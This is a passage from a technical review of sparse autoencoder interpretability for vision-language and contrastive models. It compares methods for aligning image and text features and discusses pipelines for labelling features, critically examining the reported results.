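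Dhimoïla and colleagues used artificial data to check whether their objective produces false shared features. When the image and text directions for each concept were nearly identical, a standard SAE recovered the true pattern of activations with an accuracy of 0.29, and the new objective raised this to 0.52. When the directions differed, both scored about 0.82. This fits Proposition 2, since a small enough weight should leave distinct directions alone.

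The weight has to be small. On CLIP, values below 10⁻⁴ had almost no effect, while values above 10⁻³ always produced features active on every input. These features make an image's activations resemble its caption's without representing any concept, and an explainer would find nothing in common among their examples.

The team used a weight of about 10⁻⁴ to train SAEs on six contrastive models. Reconstruction error rose from 0.141 to 0.163 on CLIP, or 16%. It rose by less than 5% on four of the others and stayed the same on SigLIP2. The paper describes reconstruction as preserved, which is fair for most of the models but understates the loss on CLIP.

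The team then measured the ratio of image-caption similarity that comes from shared features to similarity that comes from single-modality ones. This ratio rose from 0.33 to 4.23 on CLIP, and by a factor of 1.6 to 3.9 on the other models. The features that stayed in one modality often represented things with no counterpart in the other, such as badly cropped images or patterns of names in text. It is harmless for such features to stay in one modality, and there is no reason to force them to be shared.

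### Choosing features one at a time

Dhimoïla and colleagues built their SAE on a different encoder, which Costa, Fel and colleagues (2025) introduced in *From Flat to Hierarchical*. Whereas a Top-K encoder chooses all its features at once, a matching pursuit encoder chooses them in sequence:

1. Start with the whole activation vector as the remainder.
2. Find the feature whose direction best matches the remainder.
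3. Subtract that feature's contribution.
4. Repeat with what is left, for a fixed number of steps.

The toy autoencoder from the first section shows how matching pursuit differs from the Top-K rule. Its input was (1.3, 1.6, 3.0), and feature 4 had the direction (0.6, 0.8, 0). Matching pursuit first chooses feature 3 at 3.00, then feature 4 at 2.06, which leaves a remainder of (0.064, −0.048, 0). It then chooses feature 1 at only 0.064, which reduces the error further. With k = 3, the Top-K rule would instead keep feature 2 at its full output of 1.60, although feature 4 already accounts for that part of the input. The second coordinate of the rebuilt vector would then be 3.25, about twice the correct value of 1.6. A Top-K encoder learns to avoid such double counting during training, while matching pursuit prevents it by subtracting each chosen feature's contribution before choosing the next.

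Costa and colleagues found that matching pursuit SAEs reconstruct better than other SAEs with the same number of active features. On CLIP vectors from COCO, their features were also spread much more evenly between image-only and text-only than those of standard SAEs, with many near the middle of the modality score. They suggest that the first few steps capture what is specific to images or to text, so that later steps can capture what the two share. The even spread alone does not confirm this hypothesis.

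Dhimoïla and colleagues' results cast some doubt on whether a sequential encoder can remedy the split on its own. They trained several types of SAE on CLIP with 20 active features each and no reward for matching. Matching pursuit, the sequential encoder, had the lowest reconstruction error, at 0.14 compared with 0.22 for Top-K. But its ratio of similarity from shared features to similarity from single-modality features was 0.33, compared with 1.98 for Top-K. Matching pursuit also ranked below Top-K in a second comparison, with larger dictionaries and 50 active features. The doubt remains even though the two papers may both be right about what they measured, since a feature can be active on both modalities without contributing much to the match between an image and its caption.

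### Sparsity inside CLIP

*Sparse CLIP* changes CLIP's own training in two ways. It makes the final vector much longer, at 55,296 numbers, and applies ReLU, which sets negative values to zero. The loss is still contrastive, with no decoder or reconstruction. Fewer than 1% of the features are active on a typical input.

The contrastive loss encourages shared features because an image and a caption match to the extent that the same features are active on both. Since activations are never negative, a feature active only on images cannot add to the match with any caption. But in an ordinary SAE, such a feature lowers the loss whenever it improves the reconstruction of an image.

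In small trial runs, ReLU alone made the model worse, and lengthening the vector helped only when combined with ReLU. Imposing a Top-K rule from the start of training gave worse results than ReLU, which lets sparsity develop gradually.

The full-size model averaged 75.6% on six image-classification tests, compared with 75.1% for a standard model of the same architecture, but it was worse at retrieval on COCO. It ranked the right image first for 43.7% of captions, compared with 45.5% for the standard model, and a right caption first for 59.9% of images, compared with 62.7%. The researchers suspect that the sparse model concentrates on the main subject of a picture, whereas COCO captions often mention several.

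To compare their features with those of SAEs, they used a measure called Clarity. For one feature, it is the average similarity between the images that activate it:

clarity of a feature = mean cosine between e(u) and e(v), over all pairs of different images u and v that activate it

Here e(u) is the vector that OpenAI's original CLIP produces for image u. If three images activate a feature and their pairwise cosines are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, the feature's clarity is 0.8. The Clarity of the whole model is the mean clarity of all features that at least two images activate. An image that barely activates a feature counts as much as one that activates it strongly.

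On 1.2 million ImageNet images, the full-size model scored 0.549 and a sparser version scored 0.559, while two existing SAEs scored about 0.52. The average for the whole dataset was 0.485, so the differences are moderate. The scores are also not directly comparable, because one of the SAEs belongs to a smaller CLIP model and its features come from images only.

Clarity does not take text into account, so a model could score well even if its textual features were incoherent. Results for the two sparse versions weakly suggest this kind of trade-off. The sparser one had higher Clarity but was worse at retrieval in both directions, ranking the correct image first 41.8% of the time and the correct caption first 57.0% of the time. Two models are too few to establish a pattern, and retrieval accuracy is only indirectly related to the quality of textual features.

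The method's main limitation is that it produces a new model with interpretable features, so anyone who wants to understand an existing CLIP model still needs an SAE or something like it.

### Separate dictionaries, matched afterwards

Lee and colleagues' remedy is to learn separate directions for images and text. They train one SAE on images and another on text, each with half as many features as a shared SAE, so the total size is the same. Then they compute the correlation between every image feature and every text feature across the training pairs. They use the Hungarian algorithm, a standard method for optimal assignment, to find the one-to-one matching with the highest total correlation. Finally, they renumber the text features so that matched features have the same number. Renumbering doesn't change any directions, so reconstruction stays exactly as good as before.

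Results on artificial data with known directions matched the theory. When the image and text directions for a concept were close but not identical, a shared SAE tended to merge them and its errors rose, while separate SAEs kept them apart. When the directions were identical, the shared SAE did better because it needed only one column per concept.

The team also compared the methods on CLIP vectors, with 32 active features. The retrieval columns in the next table give the share of COCO searches in which a correct match ranks first.

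| Method | Reconstruction error | Image to caption | Caption to image | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared SAE | 0.090 | 6.1% | 3.4% | 15.7% |
| Shared, reward for matching activations | 0.091 | 4.7% | 2.7% | 13.0% |
| Shared, group-sparse penalty | 0.105 | 7.1% | 4.3% | 26.6% |
| Separate, unmatched | 0.089 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.1% |
| Separate, matched afterwards | 0.089 | 16.0% | 11.4% | 25.1% |

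The ordinary shared SAE reconstructs almost as well as the separate ones. We would expect this from Corollary 1, since a shared dictionary that splits its concepts is already nearly two dictionaries. The group-sparse penalty raises the reconstruction error by 17%, which is the clearest sign that sharing reduces accuracy on real data.

Matching features afterwards does much better on retrieval, but not on classification. Lee and colleagues repeated the comparison with different models, numbers of active features and a different encoder. The group-sparse penalty gave higher ImageNet accuracy than matching in six of the seven settings tested. On both larger models, even the ordinary shared SAE beat the matched ones.

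The rival methods may also have been at a disadvantage, because the comparison adds only each method's extra loss term to a Top-K SAE. The group-sparse version therefore seems to lack Kaushik and colleagues' masking, and the other version lacks the matching pursuit encoder that Dhimoïla and colleagues used.

One-to-one matching assigns a partner to nearly every live feature, even those with no real counterpart, such as a feature for bad cropping. Treating a matched pair as one multimodal feature would therefore require a minimum correlation and a check that the visual label of one feature agrees with the textual label of the other. The advantage of matching is that text has its own dictionary, so retraining the image SAE could not take features away from text.

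### Do the theorems conflict?

Kaushik and colleagues prove that a better-aligned dictionary exists, and Lee and colleagues prove that alignment reduces accuracy. Both results can be true because their assumptions differ.

Kaushik and colleagues consider n image–caption pairs in which each image vector has a positive inner product with its caption vector. They assume that a split dictionary with p columns reconstructs every vector exactly, using at most k active features with positive activations. Under these assumptions, they show that a dictionary with p + n columns can reconstruct every vector exactly using at most k + 1 active features, with every image sharing at least one active feature with its caption.

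The proof works by splitting a text direction in two. In the baseball example, the text direction can be written as

ψ = 0.58φ + 0.81r

where r is a unit vector perpendicular to the image direction φ. If r becomes a new column, a baseball caption can activate the image feature at 0.58 and the new feature at 0.81. The caption and the picture now share a feature, and neither has lost any accuracy.

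Lee and colleagues' propositions exclude this solution because they allow only one active feature per input. The shared column must then represent the concept alone, so the result is a compromise. Alignment reduces accuracy when the number of active features is fixed, and maintaining accuracy requires extra features.

Lee and colleagues object that earlier methods implicitly assume identical directions in images and text. This is a reasonable criticism of a penalty strong enough to force both onto one column, but Kaushik and colleagues' theorem requires only a positive inner product between paired vectors. However, the theorem's construction can add one column for every training pair, which would mean millions of new columns for a dictionary that had 8,192, and the guaranteed overlap can be tiny. The theorem therefore shows that alignment is possible in principle, but not that an SAE of ordinary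 size can achieve it for most concepts.

Real SAEs fall between the two sets of assumptions. With 32 active features, an SAE has some room for a second feature like r, so the loss from sharing is probably smaller than the one-feature proofs imply. But each extra feature takes a place that could have gone to another concept.

The two teams also judge success differently. Kaushik and colleagues count shared features, measure how similar their activating images and captions are, and test classification. Lee and colleagues put more weight on reconstruction error and retrieval. Each method does best on some of the measures its team emphasises, and the choice between them depends on what the dictionary is for.

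### Lost accuracy and lost labels

A drop in reconstruction accuracy doesn't necessarily make labels worse, because the same examples may still activate the feature most strongly. With a column midway between the two baseball directions, baseball pictures and captions would each produce 89% of the full encoder output (the square root of 0.79), while unrelated inputs would produce much less. The strongest examples would probably still show baseball in both modalities, so the explainer could write the same two labels as before.

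The lopsided column is riskier. When images carry 90% of the training weight, a baseball caption produces only 62% of the full output. Under the Top-K rule, other features might then displace this one, leaving it inactive on most baseball captions. Its textual label would disappear or come from the few unusual captions that still activate it. Real SAEs have separate encoder weights, which could partly compensate.

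Merging by angle would also make labels broader. A feature that combined baseball and softball pictures would need a visual label such as "bat-and-ball sports", even if accuracy fell by only 10%.

Better accuracy can make a count of labels misleading. In Kaushik and colleagues' construction, baseball captions activate both the shared feature and the new feature r. An explainer might label both features "baseball", which would raise the number of textual labels without adding a concept.

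The evidence is more about the features than their labels. Lee and colleagues report higher monosemanticity scores for their separately trained features than for shared ones, in both images and text. Kaushik and colleagues report higher scores for group-sparse features than for standard ones. Neither team wrote textual labels from activating captions and tested them. Running the same explainer and label tests on a group-sparse dictionary and a matched pair of dictionaries would show directly whether the 17% difference in reconstruction error affects the labels.

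## Reusing a language model's labelled features for images

In a generative vision-language model, image patches pass through the same layers as text. Researchers can therefore run an SAE trained only on text over the patches, see which features activate, and look up their existing labels. This takes much less compute than training an SAE on both modalities. *Interpretability Transfer from Language to Vision via Sparse Autoencoders* (Kravets, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 language models, took about 20% of the compute used for GPT-3. Relabelling the features of the smallest Gemma 2 model would also take about half a million requests to a language model. Reusing the labels only helps if they also describe the image patches that activate the features.

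### Text labels on photographs

Chen, Gallifant and colleagues tried this on a version of LLaVA built on Gemma-2B. Their SAE had 16,384 features and was trained on the original Gemma-2B, before LLaVA's training on images. They used CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs of 100 kinds of object, with 100 pictures of each. After discarding features that appeared more than 1,000 times, they listed the features that most pictures of a class had in common. The next table gives the label of the top feature for three classes and the number of pictures, out of 100, that had that feature.

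| Class | Layer 0 | Layer 6 | Layer 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dolphin | Cooking recipes and server deployment (30) | The book *The Blue Zones* (25) | Oceanic fauna and their habitats (77) |
| Skyscraper | Real estate listings and office spaces (11) | Magnification and inspection (32) | Buildings and structures (87) |
| Cloud | Possessive pronouns (4) | Weather conditions (24) | Divine creation and celestial glory (92) |

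The labels are mostly useless at layer 0 and mostly sensible by layer 12, but clouds are an exception. The second most common layer 12 feature for clouds, which appeared in 89 of the 100 pictures, was labelled "terms related to cloud computing and infrastructure". That label may well be fair for the texts that activate the feature, but it is wrong for photographs of the sky. Broadening it to cover both would make it less precise for text.

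The team also trained a simple classifier to name the object from the SAE features, and reported a macro F1 score (an accuracy measure averaged over classes) nearly matching the 0.85 of LLaVA's own image encoder. Features from layer 10 did better than those from layers 6 and 17. This is good evidence that text features preserve a lot of visual information. It is much weaker evidence for the labels, because a classifier can use the cloud-computing feature to recognise clouds whatever its label.

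Chen and colleagues described their post as work in progress. The same group's follow-up, *Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability* (Gallifant, Chen and colleagues, 2025), applied Gemma Scope SAEs to another model, PaliGemma 2, and added pictures of flowers and Indian dishes. The group called the results promising but preliminary.

### Fit by layer

LLaVA's training changes the language model, so a bad label in these tests could mean that the feature had changed since the explainer labelled it. Venhoff, Khakzar and colleagues (2025), in *How Visual Representations Map to Language Feature Space in Multimodal LLMs*, removed this problem by freezing both CLIP's image encoder and the language model, Gemma-2-2B-it. They trained only the linear projection between the two, which has to express pictures in terms the language model can already process. At each of the model's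 26 layers, they ran the matching Gemma Scope SAE on the patches and took three measurements:

- **Reconstruction error:** the SAE's usual squared error, averaged over patches.
- **Sparsity:** the mean number of active features per patch, divided by the size of the dictionary. If 80 of 16,384 features are active, this is 0.5%. A higher value means that the SAE needs more features per patch.
- **Label match:** the share of images for which GPT-4o judged that at least one of the three most active features had a label strongly matching something in the picture.

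Before choosing the three features, the team removed features that were active on more than 5% of the images or more than 0.5% of the original text data, because these rarely mean anything specific. For comparison, they gave the model the same information as text by replacing the image with the written answer to the question about it.

All three measurements converged around layer 18. In earlier layers, the patches had high reconstruction error, activated too many features and rarely matched the labels. Venhoff and colleagues concluded that visual representations become language features only in the middle-to-late layers.

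Patches may have language-like meaning in the early layers even if the SAE fits them poorly there. *LatentLens* (Krojer, Nayak and colleagues, 2026) compared patch vectors with the vectors of words in about three million captions. GPT-5 then judged whether any of the five closest words described the patch or something related to it. Averaged over 15 models and all the layers tested, 68% of patches passed. For patches in the early layers, and even at the input, the closest word vectors usually came from the middle layers of the language model, such as layer 8 or 16. An SAE trained on text at layer 0 would then be the wrong dictionary for patches at layer 0, because text vectors there still represent words without their context. Running the layer 8 SAE on patches from the earliest layers would be a simple test of this explanation.

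In *Representations of Text and Images Align From Layer One*, Wybitul, Rando and colleagues (2026) challenged the late-alignment view more directly, using Gemma 3. They took the model's vector for a word such as "Jupiter" and adjusted the pixels of a grey image until its patches produced a similar vector at a chosen layer. They then tested whether GPT-5, which played no part in the adjustment, could recognise Jupiter in the result. If it could, the two representations must have had something in common. At layer 1, GPT-5 recognised more than half of the animals and 70% of the seasons, but it had a hint about the category, and a guess among four seasons is right a quarter of the time. Without hints, it reliably recognised only the animals.

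A smaller experiment on PaliGemma supports the same conclusion. In *Process then Retrieve*, Shanbhag, Mandala and colleagues (2026) copied activations from layers 2–4 into layers 15–17. The model's output hardly changed when they copied patch activations, but it changed drastically when they copied text activations. The late convergence that Venhoff and colleagues measured therefore probably reflects how well text SAEs fit patches, but it is a poor guide to when visual meaning first appears.

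The poor fit in early layers is still a practical problem for anyone who wants to reuse the labels. It may affect the layers that matter most, since Rajaram and colleagues found that erasing LLaVA-NeXT's image patches after layer 12 had almost no effect on the coherence of its descriptions.

### Training the projector to fit the SAE

Kravets and colleagues deal with this by training the patches to fit the text features. Their method, VISTA, freezes the image encoder, the language model and the text SAEs. As in the experiment by Venhoff and colleagues, the only part that changes is the linear projector. Training works as follows:

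1. As in LLaVA, the language model receives the projected patches, here 256 per picture, with a question or instruction and predicts the answer. The cross-entropy loss penalises it for giving the correct words a low probability.
2. At each of the first five layers, the text SAE encodes and rebuilds every patch vector. The average squared error is the SAE loss.
3. The sum of the two losses determines how the projector changes.

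The SAE loss is an ordinary reconstruction error, but here it trains the vectors instead of the dictionary. The vectors change until the fixed dictionary can rebuild them.

In a toy example, a text SAE has only two features, "dog" with direction (1, 0, 0) and "grass" with direction (0, 1, 0). The projector maps an image patch of a pug to (0.8, 0, 0.6). The SAE reconstructs this as (0.8, 0, 0), so the squared error is 0.6² = 0.36. The projector can remove the error by setting the third number to zero, and the patch then fits "dog" perfectly. But if the third number distinguished pugs from other dogs, the language model can no longer tell the breed. The cross-entropy loss discourages this only if the training answers depend on the breed.

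### The matching rate

Kravets and colleagues check whether the labels now describe the images by repeating the label-match measurement at each layer, with labels from the website Neuronpedia. Their "matching rate" is the share of images in which at least one of the three most active features has a label that fits something visible.

With Gemma-2-2B and DINOv2, an image encoder trained without text, the SAE loss roughly tripled the matching rate on average. The rate was 0.63 on ordinary images and 0.58 on 500 sketches, paintings and other pictures unlike the training data.

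These rates can be high even when most labels don't fit, because one fitting label out of three counts as a match. If each label had an independent 28% chance of fitting, the matching rate would be 1 − 0.72³, or 0.63. A broad label such as "outdoor scenes" would also match many images by chance. Scoring the same labels against randomly chosen images would show how much of the rate is due to chance, though chance alone would not easily explain a threefold rise.

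The results also suggest that late alignment is not a general rule. Without the SAE loss, both Gemma models behaved as Venhoff and colleagues had described, but LLaMA-3.1-8B never converged. At every depth, its patches had high reconstruction error and activated too many features, and the matching rate was low. With the SAE loss, patches fitted the text features from the first layer in all three models. However, the LLaMA SAEs came from a different collection, Llama Scope, so the SAEs, rather than the language model, could explain the failure to converge.

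### Removing and replacing objects

A label could match the picture even if the feature had no influence on what the model writes, so Kravets and colleagues tested that influence by editing the patches covering an object in 100 COCO photographs. They subtracted 10 times the "cat" feature's direction from those patches to remove a cat, and added 10 times the "dog" direction to replace it with a dog. A language model scored the new description 0 if the edit failed, 1 if it worked but the description contained invented details, and 2 if it worked cleanly. The next table shows the mean scores with Gemma-2-2B as VISTA's language model.

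| Method | Image encoder | Removal | Replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAE on whole-image vectors | CLIP | 1.06 | 0.65 |
| SAE on the encoder's patches | CLIP | 0.65 | 0.99 |
| VISTA | DINOv2 | 1.43 | 1.46 |
| VISTA | CLIP | 0.40 | 0.18 |
| Same edits, no SAE loss in training | DINOv2 | 0.22 | 0.06 |

VISTA's gains of 35% for removal and 47% for replacement are relative to the best vision-only score in each column. They are increases in a score out of 2, not in the share of successful edits. Only 47 out of 100 edits were clean removals, and another 49 removals came with invented details. When the team removed a cat from a couch, for example, the model described a person in a red scarf sitting there.

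The comparison also changes both the method and the encoder, since the vision-only methods use CLIP and the winning version of VISTA uses DINOv2. With CLIP, VISTA did worse than both vision-only methods. The SAE loss clearly matters, because DINOv2 scored close to zero without it, but the encoder matters too.

CLIP's weakness seems to be locating objects. The team checked whether the patch that most strongly activated a feature such as "cat" was inside the box around the cat. The patch was inside the box in 93% of cases with DINOv2 but only 20% with CLIP. A text label can therefore fit the picture without describing the patch that activated the feature, and the matching rate would not detect this.

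### Who bears the cost

VISTA does not change how well the labels fit text-only inputs, because the language model and the SAE are frozen and every text produces the same feature activations as before. Kravets and colleagues did not test the textual labels, and for text without images they didn't need to. But when text follows an image, its tokens take in information from the image patches, so a new projector can change which features they activate. The paper does not test whether the labels still fit those tokens.

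The team did measure visual accuracy on GQA, a set of questions about images. The next table shows the percentage of correct answers without and with the SAE loss.

| Language model | CLIP | DINOv2 | I-JEPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 43.0 → 41.0 | 43.5 → 42.1 | 40.5 → 39.2 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 49.6 → 44.2 | 47.4 → 47.3 | 44.9 → 42.4 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 41.3 → 44.5 | 41.0 → 51.6 | 39.6 → 44.5 |

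Accuracy fell in all six Gemma combinations and rose in all three with LLaMA. Scores on the perception part of MME, another benchmark, also fell by 3–21% for Gemma and rose by 7–16% for LLaMA. Kravets and colleagues suggest that the SAE loss acts as a regulariser in LLaMA, steering training towards a better solution. But without the loss, the LLaMA models scored lower on GQA than the much smaller Gemma-2-2B with the same encoders, so their projectors may simply have been poorly trained, with a lot of room for improvement.

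Applying the loss to five layers was a compromise. In tests with DINOv2 and Gemma-2-2B, using more layers raised the matching rate up to a point, but using only the first five kept benchmark performance closest to the original. The team measured performance as an average over four benchmarks. Their published results imply that this average fell only from 49.5 to 49.4, because gains on two benchmarks nearly offset losses on GQA and MME. The perception score alone fell by 6.5%.

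Nobody measured how much visual detail is lost because it has no text feature. Kravets and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and note that rare concepts may activate broader, less precise features. Their reconstruction error doesn't measure the loss, because they compute it after the projector may have discarded whatever the SAE cannot rebuild. In the toy example, the error is zero because the pug has become a generic dog. A better test would compare how well the constrained and unconstrained models distinguish dog breeds, textures or shades of colour.

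Larger text SAEs might supply some of the missing features. Another option is to adapt the text SAE to the vision-language model, but its textual features might then change. *Towards Understanding Multimodal Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that retraining from an existing language dictionary works better than starting from random values. In similar experiments, Batra and colleagues typically classed only about 5% of features as adapted. If the other 95% keep their meaning, relabelling would take far fewer than half a million requests, but someone would first have to test the old labels on the new activations.

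## Writing a visual label and a textual label

When a feature has no usable label, researchers write one from its activating examples. This is harder for images than for text, because the explainer has to recognise what each marked region shows before it can find what the regions have in common.

### From activations to a label

Most automatic pipelines follow the same five steps:

1. Run a dataset through the vision-language model and its SAE, and record which features are active on each patch or token.
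2. For each feature, rank the images and the texts by how strongly they activate it, and keep the top few of each.
3. Mark the patches or tokens on which the feature is active.
4. Give the marked examples to an explainer and ask what they have in common.
5. Accept "no common concept" as an answer.

The dataset limits which concepts a label can name, and a large image dataset produces many activations to process. Zhang and colleagues ran 46,684 images through LLaVA-NeXT. With 576 patches per image and up to 256 active features per patch, that makes about 27 million patches and up to 6.9 billion activations. A concept found in one image out of 10,000 would still appear in only four or five of these images, barely enough for a set of five examples. The team acknowledges that the dataset was too small and that they may have mistaken some features for inactive ones.

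Ferrando, Lopez-Cuena and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering* that searching more images improved the labels, but the gains shrank beyond about 15,000 images. Their dictionary had 8,192 features, a sixteenth as many as Zhang and colleagues', so a larger dictionary would probably need more images.

The textual label also depends on the choice of texts. Lanza and colleagues use questions and answers about images, while Liao and colleagues use one-sentence captions that a model wrote for each image. Captions mostly name visible things, so no caption may activate a feature for polite refusals or computer code, and that feature could be left without a textual label.

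To rank the examples, pipelines usually average a feature's activation over the whole input. For images, this favours pictures where the concept covers a large area. An activation of 10 on six of the 576 patches averages 0.10, while an activation of 2 on 200 patches averages 0.69. For text, the average depends on length. If the word "kayak" activates a feature at 8 and no other token activates it, the average is 0.8 in a 10-token sentence but 0.08 in a 100-token answer.

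Text is easy to mark. Lanza and colleagues put brackets around the activating tokens, which leaves the rest of the sentence readable. For a feature they label "Breakfast food", the marked tokens include "eggs" and "bacon" but also "and" and "like", and the surrounding words make the topic clear. Marking image patches requires altering the image, either by blacking out the inactive patches or by overlaying a heatmap.

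The last step keeps the explainer from inventing a concept for noise, but the wording of the prompt determines how often it gives no label. Under Zhang and colleagues' prompt, the explainer gives no description if only a few scattered spots are visible. A feature for small things, such as distant street signs, could easily go unlabelled under this rule. Under Liao and colleagues' prompt, the explainer first checks whether a very small region is part of a larger object or background. For text, Lanza and colleagues' prompt allows the answer "No textual concept" when the snippets are too diverse or vague.

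### The usual baseline for images

Later work on visual labels often starts from Zhang and colleagues' pipeline. They trained an SAE with 131,072 features on layer 25 of LLaVA-NeXT-8B, using about 779,000 samples of the model's fine-tuning data. They evaluated the labels on 5,000 of these features.

For each feature, they averaged the activation over an image's 576 patches and kept the five images with the highest averages. They blacked out all but the most activated patches in each image. They then showed the five masked images together to the explainer, LLaVA-OV-72B, a much larger vision-language model, and asked for a short, literal description of what the visible regions had in common. The prompt included "mesh-like structures" as an example answer.

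The explainer's answers were often wordy, so a small language model, LLaMA-3.1-8B, shortened them. For one feature, the explainer's answer was that the highlighted regions consistently showed railway tracks, with variations in lighting and perspective. The shortened label was "Railway tracks".

Lanza and colleagues, who use this pipeline as their baseline, report that it gave visual labels to 1,391 of the first 5,000 features, or 28%. Some of the rest were probably dead or active only on text, so the figure doesn't measure how often the explainer failed on features with a clear visual meaning.

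Zhang and colleagues also had two experts check whether each of 60 labels matched the visible regions, and 75% of the 120 judgements were positive. GPT-4o approved 89% of a larger set of 600 cases. The gap was widest for labels that named colours, which the experts approved 60% of the time and GPT-4o 92%. The experts' judgements suggest that roughly a quarter of the labels were wrong, though the sample is small, with about 20 judgements per category.

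### What a black mask removes

A mask is meant to stop the explainer from describing the wrong part of a picture, but it can also hide useful context. If a feature is active on 12 of 576 patches, the mask hides 98% of the image, which removes the rest of the object, its surroundings and any indication of its size. A patch of brown fur could then belong to a dog, a bear or a rug.

The label also has to fit all five images. Suppose a feature responds to dogs' ears, and the five masks leave one recognisable ear and four scraps of brown fur. The correct label is "dog's ear", but only one image clearly supports it, so the explainer is likely to produce a vaguer label that fits all five, such as "brown furry texture". Lanza and colleagues object to masking in general, arguing that it removes too much context and makes labels less accurate.

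The active patches may also lie outside the object that the feature represents. In VISTA, object features were usually most active outside the object when CLIP was the image encoder. LLaVA-NeXT also uses CLIP, so if its features behave similarly, a mask could hide a cat and show the explainer a piece of carpet. The VISTA result comes from SAEs trained on text, so the problem may be less severe in an SAE trained on image patches.

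Lanza and colleagues found that black masks made CLIP and ALIGN, a similar model, less reliable for scoring labels, so they blurred the inactive patches instead. They kept the black masks for the explainer but also gave it the question and answer that accompany each image.

A heatmap leaves the whole picture visible and uses colour to show where the feature is active. Ferrando and colleagues compared heatmaps with masks on SAEs for the image encoders of Gemma 3 and InternVL3. In one test, they used an image generator to make pictures from each label and measured how often these activated the feature more strongly than random photographs did. For Gemma 3, the rate was 72% with masks and 79% with heatmaps. For InternVL3, it was about 77% with both.

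Masks did slightly better on overlap between the labelled object and the active patches. The loss from masking therefore seems to depend on the model and on what the label is for. A heatmap can help the explainer name the object, but a mask keeps the label closer to the region that activates the feature.

### Describing each region before summarising

Liao and colleagues argue that the usual pipeline asks too much of the explainer at once, because it has to recognise fragments, ignore noise and find a common concept in a single step. They divide the work between two models:

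1. Qwen3-VL-8B, a vision-language model, describes the active region of one image at a time. It receives the original image and the masked version, and the prompt tells it to describe only the visible region.
2. Qwen3-30B, a language model, receives the descriptions for a feature's ten images and summarises them in a short phrase. If it finds nothing in common, it returns "no common characteristic".

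The language model also summarises the activating captions and scores how well the visual and textual labels agree. The paper describes two ways of producing the textual label. In one, the summariser receives the marked captions directly. In the other, a language model first describes the marked words in each caption, as the vision-language model does for images.

Before the first stage, the team enlarges each mask by one patch in every direction, a step they call dilation. A single active patch can grow into a block of nine, so the model can see what surrounds it. They do the same for text by adding one token on each side of the marked words.

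They also change how they choose the images. An algorithm divides each image into 20 regions by grouping patches that are close together and that the model's attention links strongly. These are the same kind of regions that their SAE training uses. Each image then gets a score:

score = (mean activation) × (largest IoU between the active patches and any region)

IoU, or intersection over union, is the number of patches that two areas share divided by the number in at least one of them. It is 1 if the areas are identical and 0 if they don't overlap. The next table shows the calculation using two invented images for the same feature.

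| | Image A | Image B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean activation | 2.0 | 3.0 |
| Active patches | 10 | 30 |
| Patches in the best-matching region | 12 | 20 |
| Patches in both | 8 | 6 |
| IoU | 8/14 = 0.57 | 6/44 = 0.14 |
| Score | 1.14 | 0.41 |

Image B has the higher activation, but Liao and colleagues' score ranks image A first because A's active patches nearly fill one region, while B's are scattered.

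This ranking makes the images easier to describe, but it can also hide what the feature does. In the paper's illustration, a feature for rice is most active on a picture of a rice-coloured shelf. The team treats this activation as noise and prefers a picture where the activation is weaker but the active patches cover only the rice. If the feature often responds to shelves of that colour, "pale grainy surface" might be a better label than "rice", and the ranking would make "rice" look more accurate than it is.

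### What the identification rate counts

Liao and colleagues compared their two-stage pipeline with direct summarisation, in which one vision-language model, Qwen3-VL-30B, receives all the marked examples and names the shared concept. At layer 5 of Qwen2.5-VL, the pipeline identified 98.8% of features, compared with 66.4% for direct summarisation.

Only the two-stage pipeline produced a visual label for the Big Ben feature, although both methods found the name in the captions.

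Part of the improvement may come from the original images, which the two-stage pipeline supplies alongside the masks. The paper's description suggests that the direct method received only the masked versions. Giving both methods the originals would show how much of the gain comes from describing the regions one at a time.

A feature counts as identified if it has a visual label, a textual label or both, so the identification rate for visual labels alone is lower than 98.8%. In the paper's breakdown for the standard SAE at layer 5, 95% of the identified features had a visual label and 82% had a textual one.

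An identified label may also be wrong. A pipeline that labelled every feature "object" would have a rate of 100%. The prompt for Liao and colleagues' summariser tells it to ignore up to two deviating descriptions, but one worked example in the same prompt is more lenient. Of its ten descriptions, two are of eyes, two are of surprised faces with wide eyes, one is of a giraffe's leg, one is of straw, and four say that no description was possible. The example's answer is "human eye with expressive features", although only four of the descriptions support it. A summariser that follows this example will label many noisy features.

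The agreement scores give another reason for caution. Among features of the standard SAE with both labels at layer 5, 71% scored zero, which under the scoring prompt means that the labels name different or conflicting concepts. Some of these features may have two meanings, like the feature for pugs and the word "umpire". In other cases, at least one label is probably wrong. Having people check a sample would help to tell these cases apart, but the team did not do this.

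### A fixed vocabulary or free text

An older way to label a feature is to choose the best match from a fixed list of concepts. Network Dissection uses images in which people have marked concepts such as objects, parts and materials. It chooses the concept whose marked regions overlap most with the regions where a neuron is active. CLIP-Dissect needs only a word list and a set of unlabelled images. It uses CLIP to score every word against every image, then chooses the word whose scores best match the neuron's activations.

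*Sparse CLIP* can name features directly after the words that activate them most. Its "dog" and "cat" features also activate on photographs, abstract logos and writing in images, and one word is an adequate label for all of these.

Many features need a label longer than one word. Zhang and colleagues describe a feature that responds to "Barcelona" on street signs, and Liao and colleagues describe one for dogs with their tongues out. A word list would probably reduce these to "sign" and "dog", or to "Barcelona" and "tongue". Zhang and colleagues chose free text because they expect large multimodal models to contain hundreds of thousands of concepts, far more than people could list and annotate in advance.

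Every feature also has a best match in a fixed vocabulary, even when its examples have nothing in common. Matching therefore needs a minimum score, below which a feature gets no label, just as a prompt for free text can allow the answer "no common concept".

The main advantage of a vocabulary is that its labels are easy to compare. If a feature's images and texts are both matched to "dog", the labels agree, and repeating the matching with the same inputs gives the same result. Free-text labels such as "Big Ben" and "tall ornate clock tower with pointed spire" require another model to judge whether they agree, which can also make mistakes.

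But a list of words may suit text better than images. A feature that activates on the token "paddle" can be labelled exactly with that word, whereas an unusual texture or arrangement of shapes may have no common name. Using the same list for both modalities would be consistent, but it could still favour text.

### Labels taken from the context

A label can describe an image accurately and still be wrong about what the feature responds to. Ferrando and colleagues found a feature that the ordinary method labelled "Bird perched on a branch amidst blossoms", but the feature appears to respond to the branches. Birds often sit on branches, so the images that activated the feature most strongly included birds, and the explainer described the more noticeable object.

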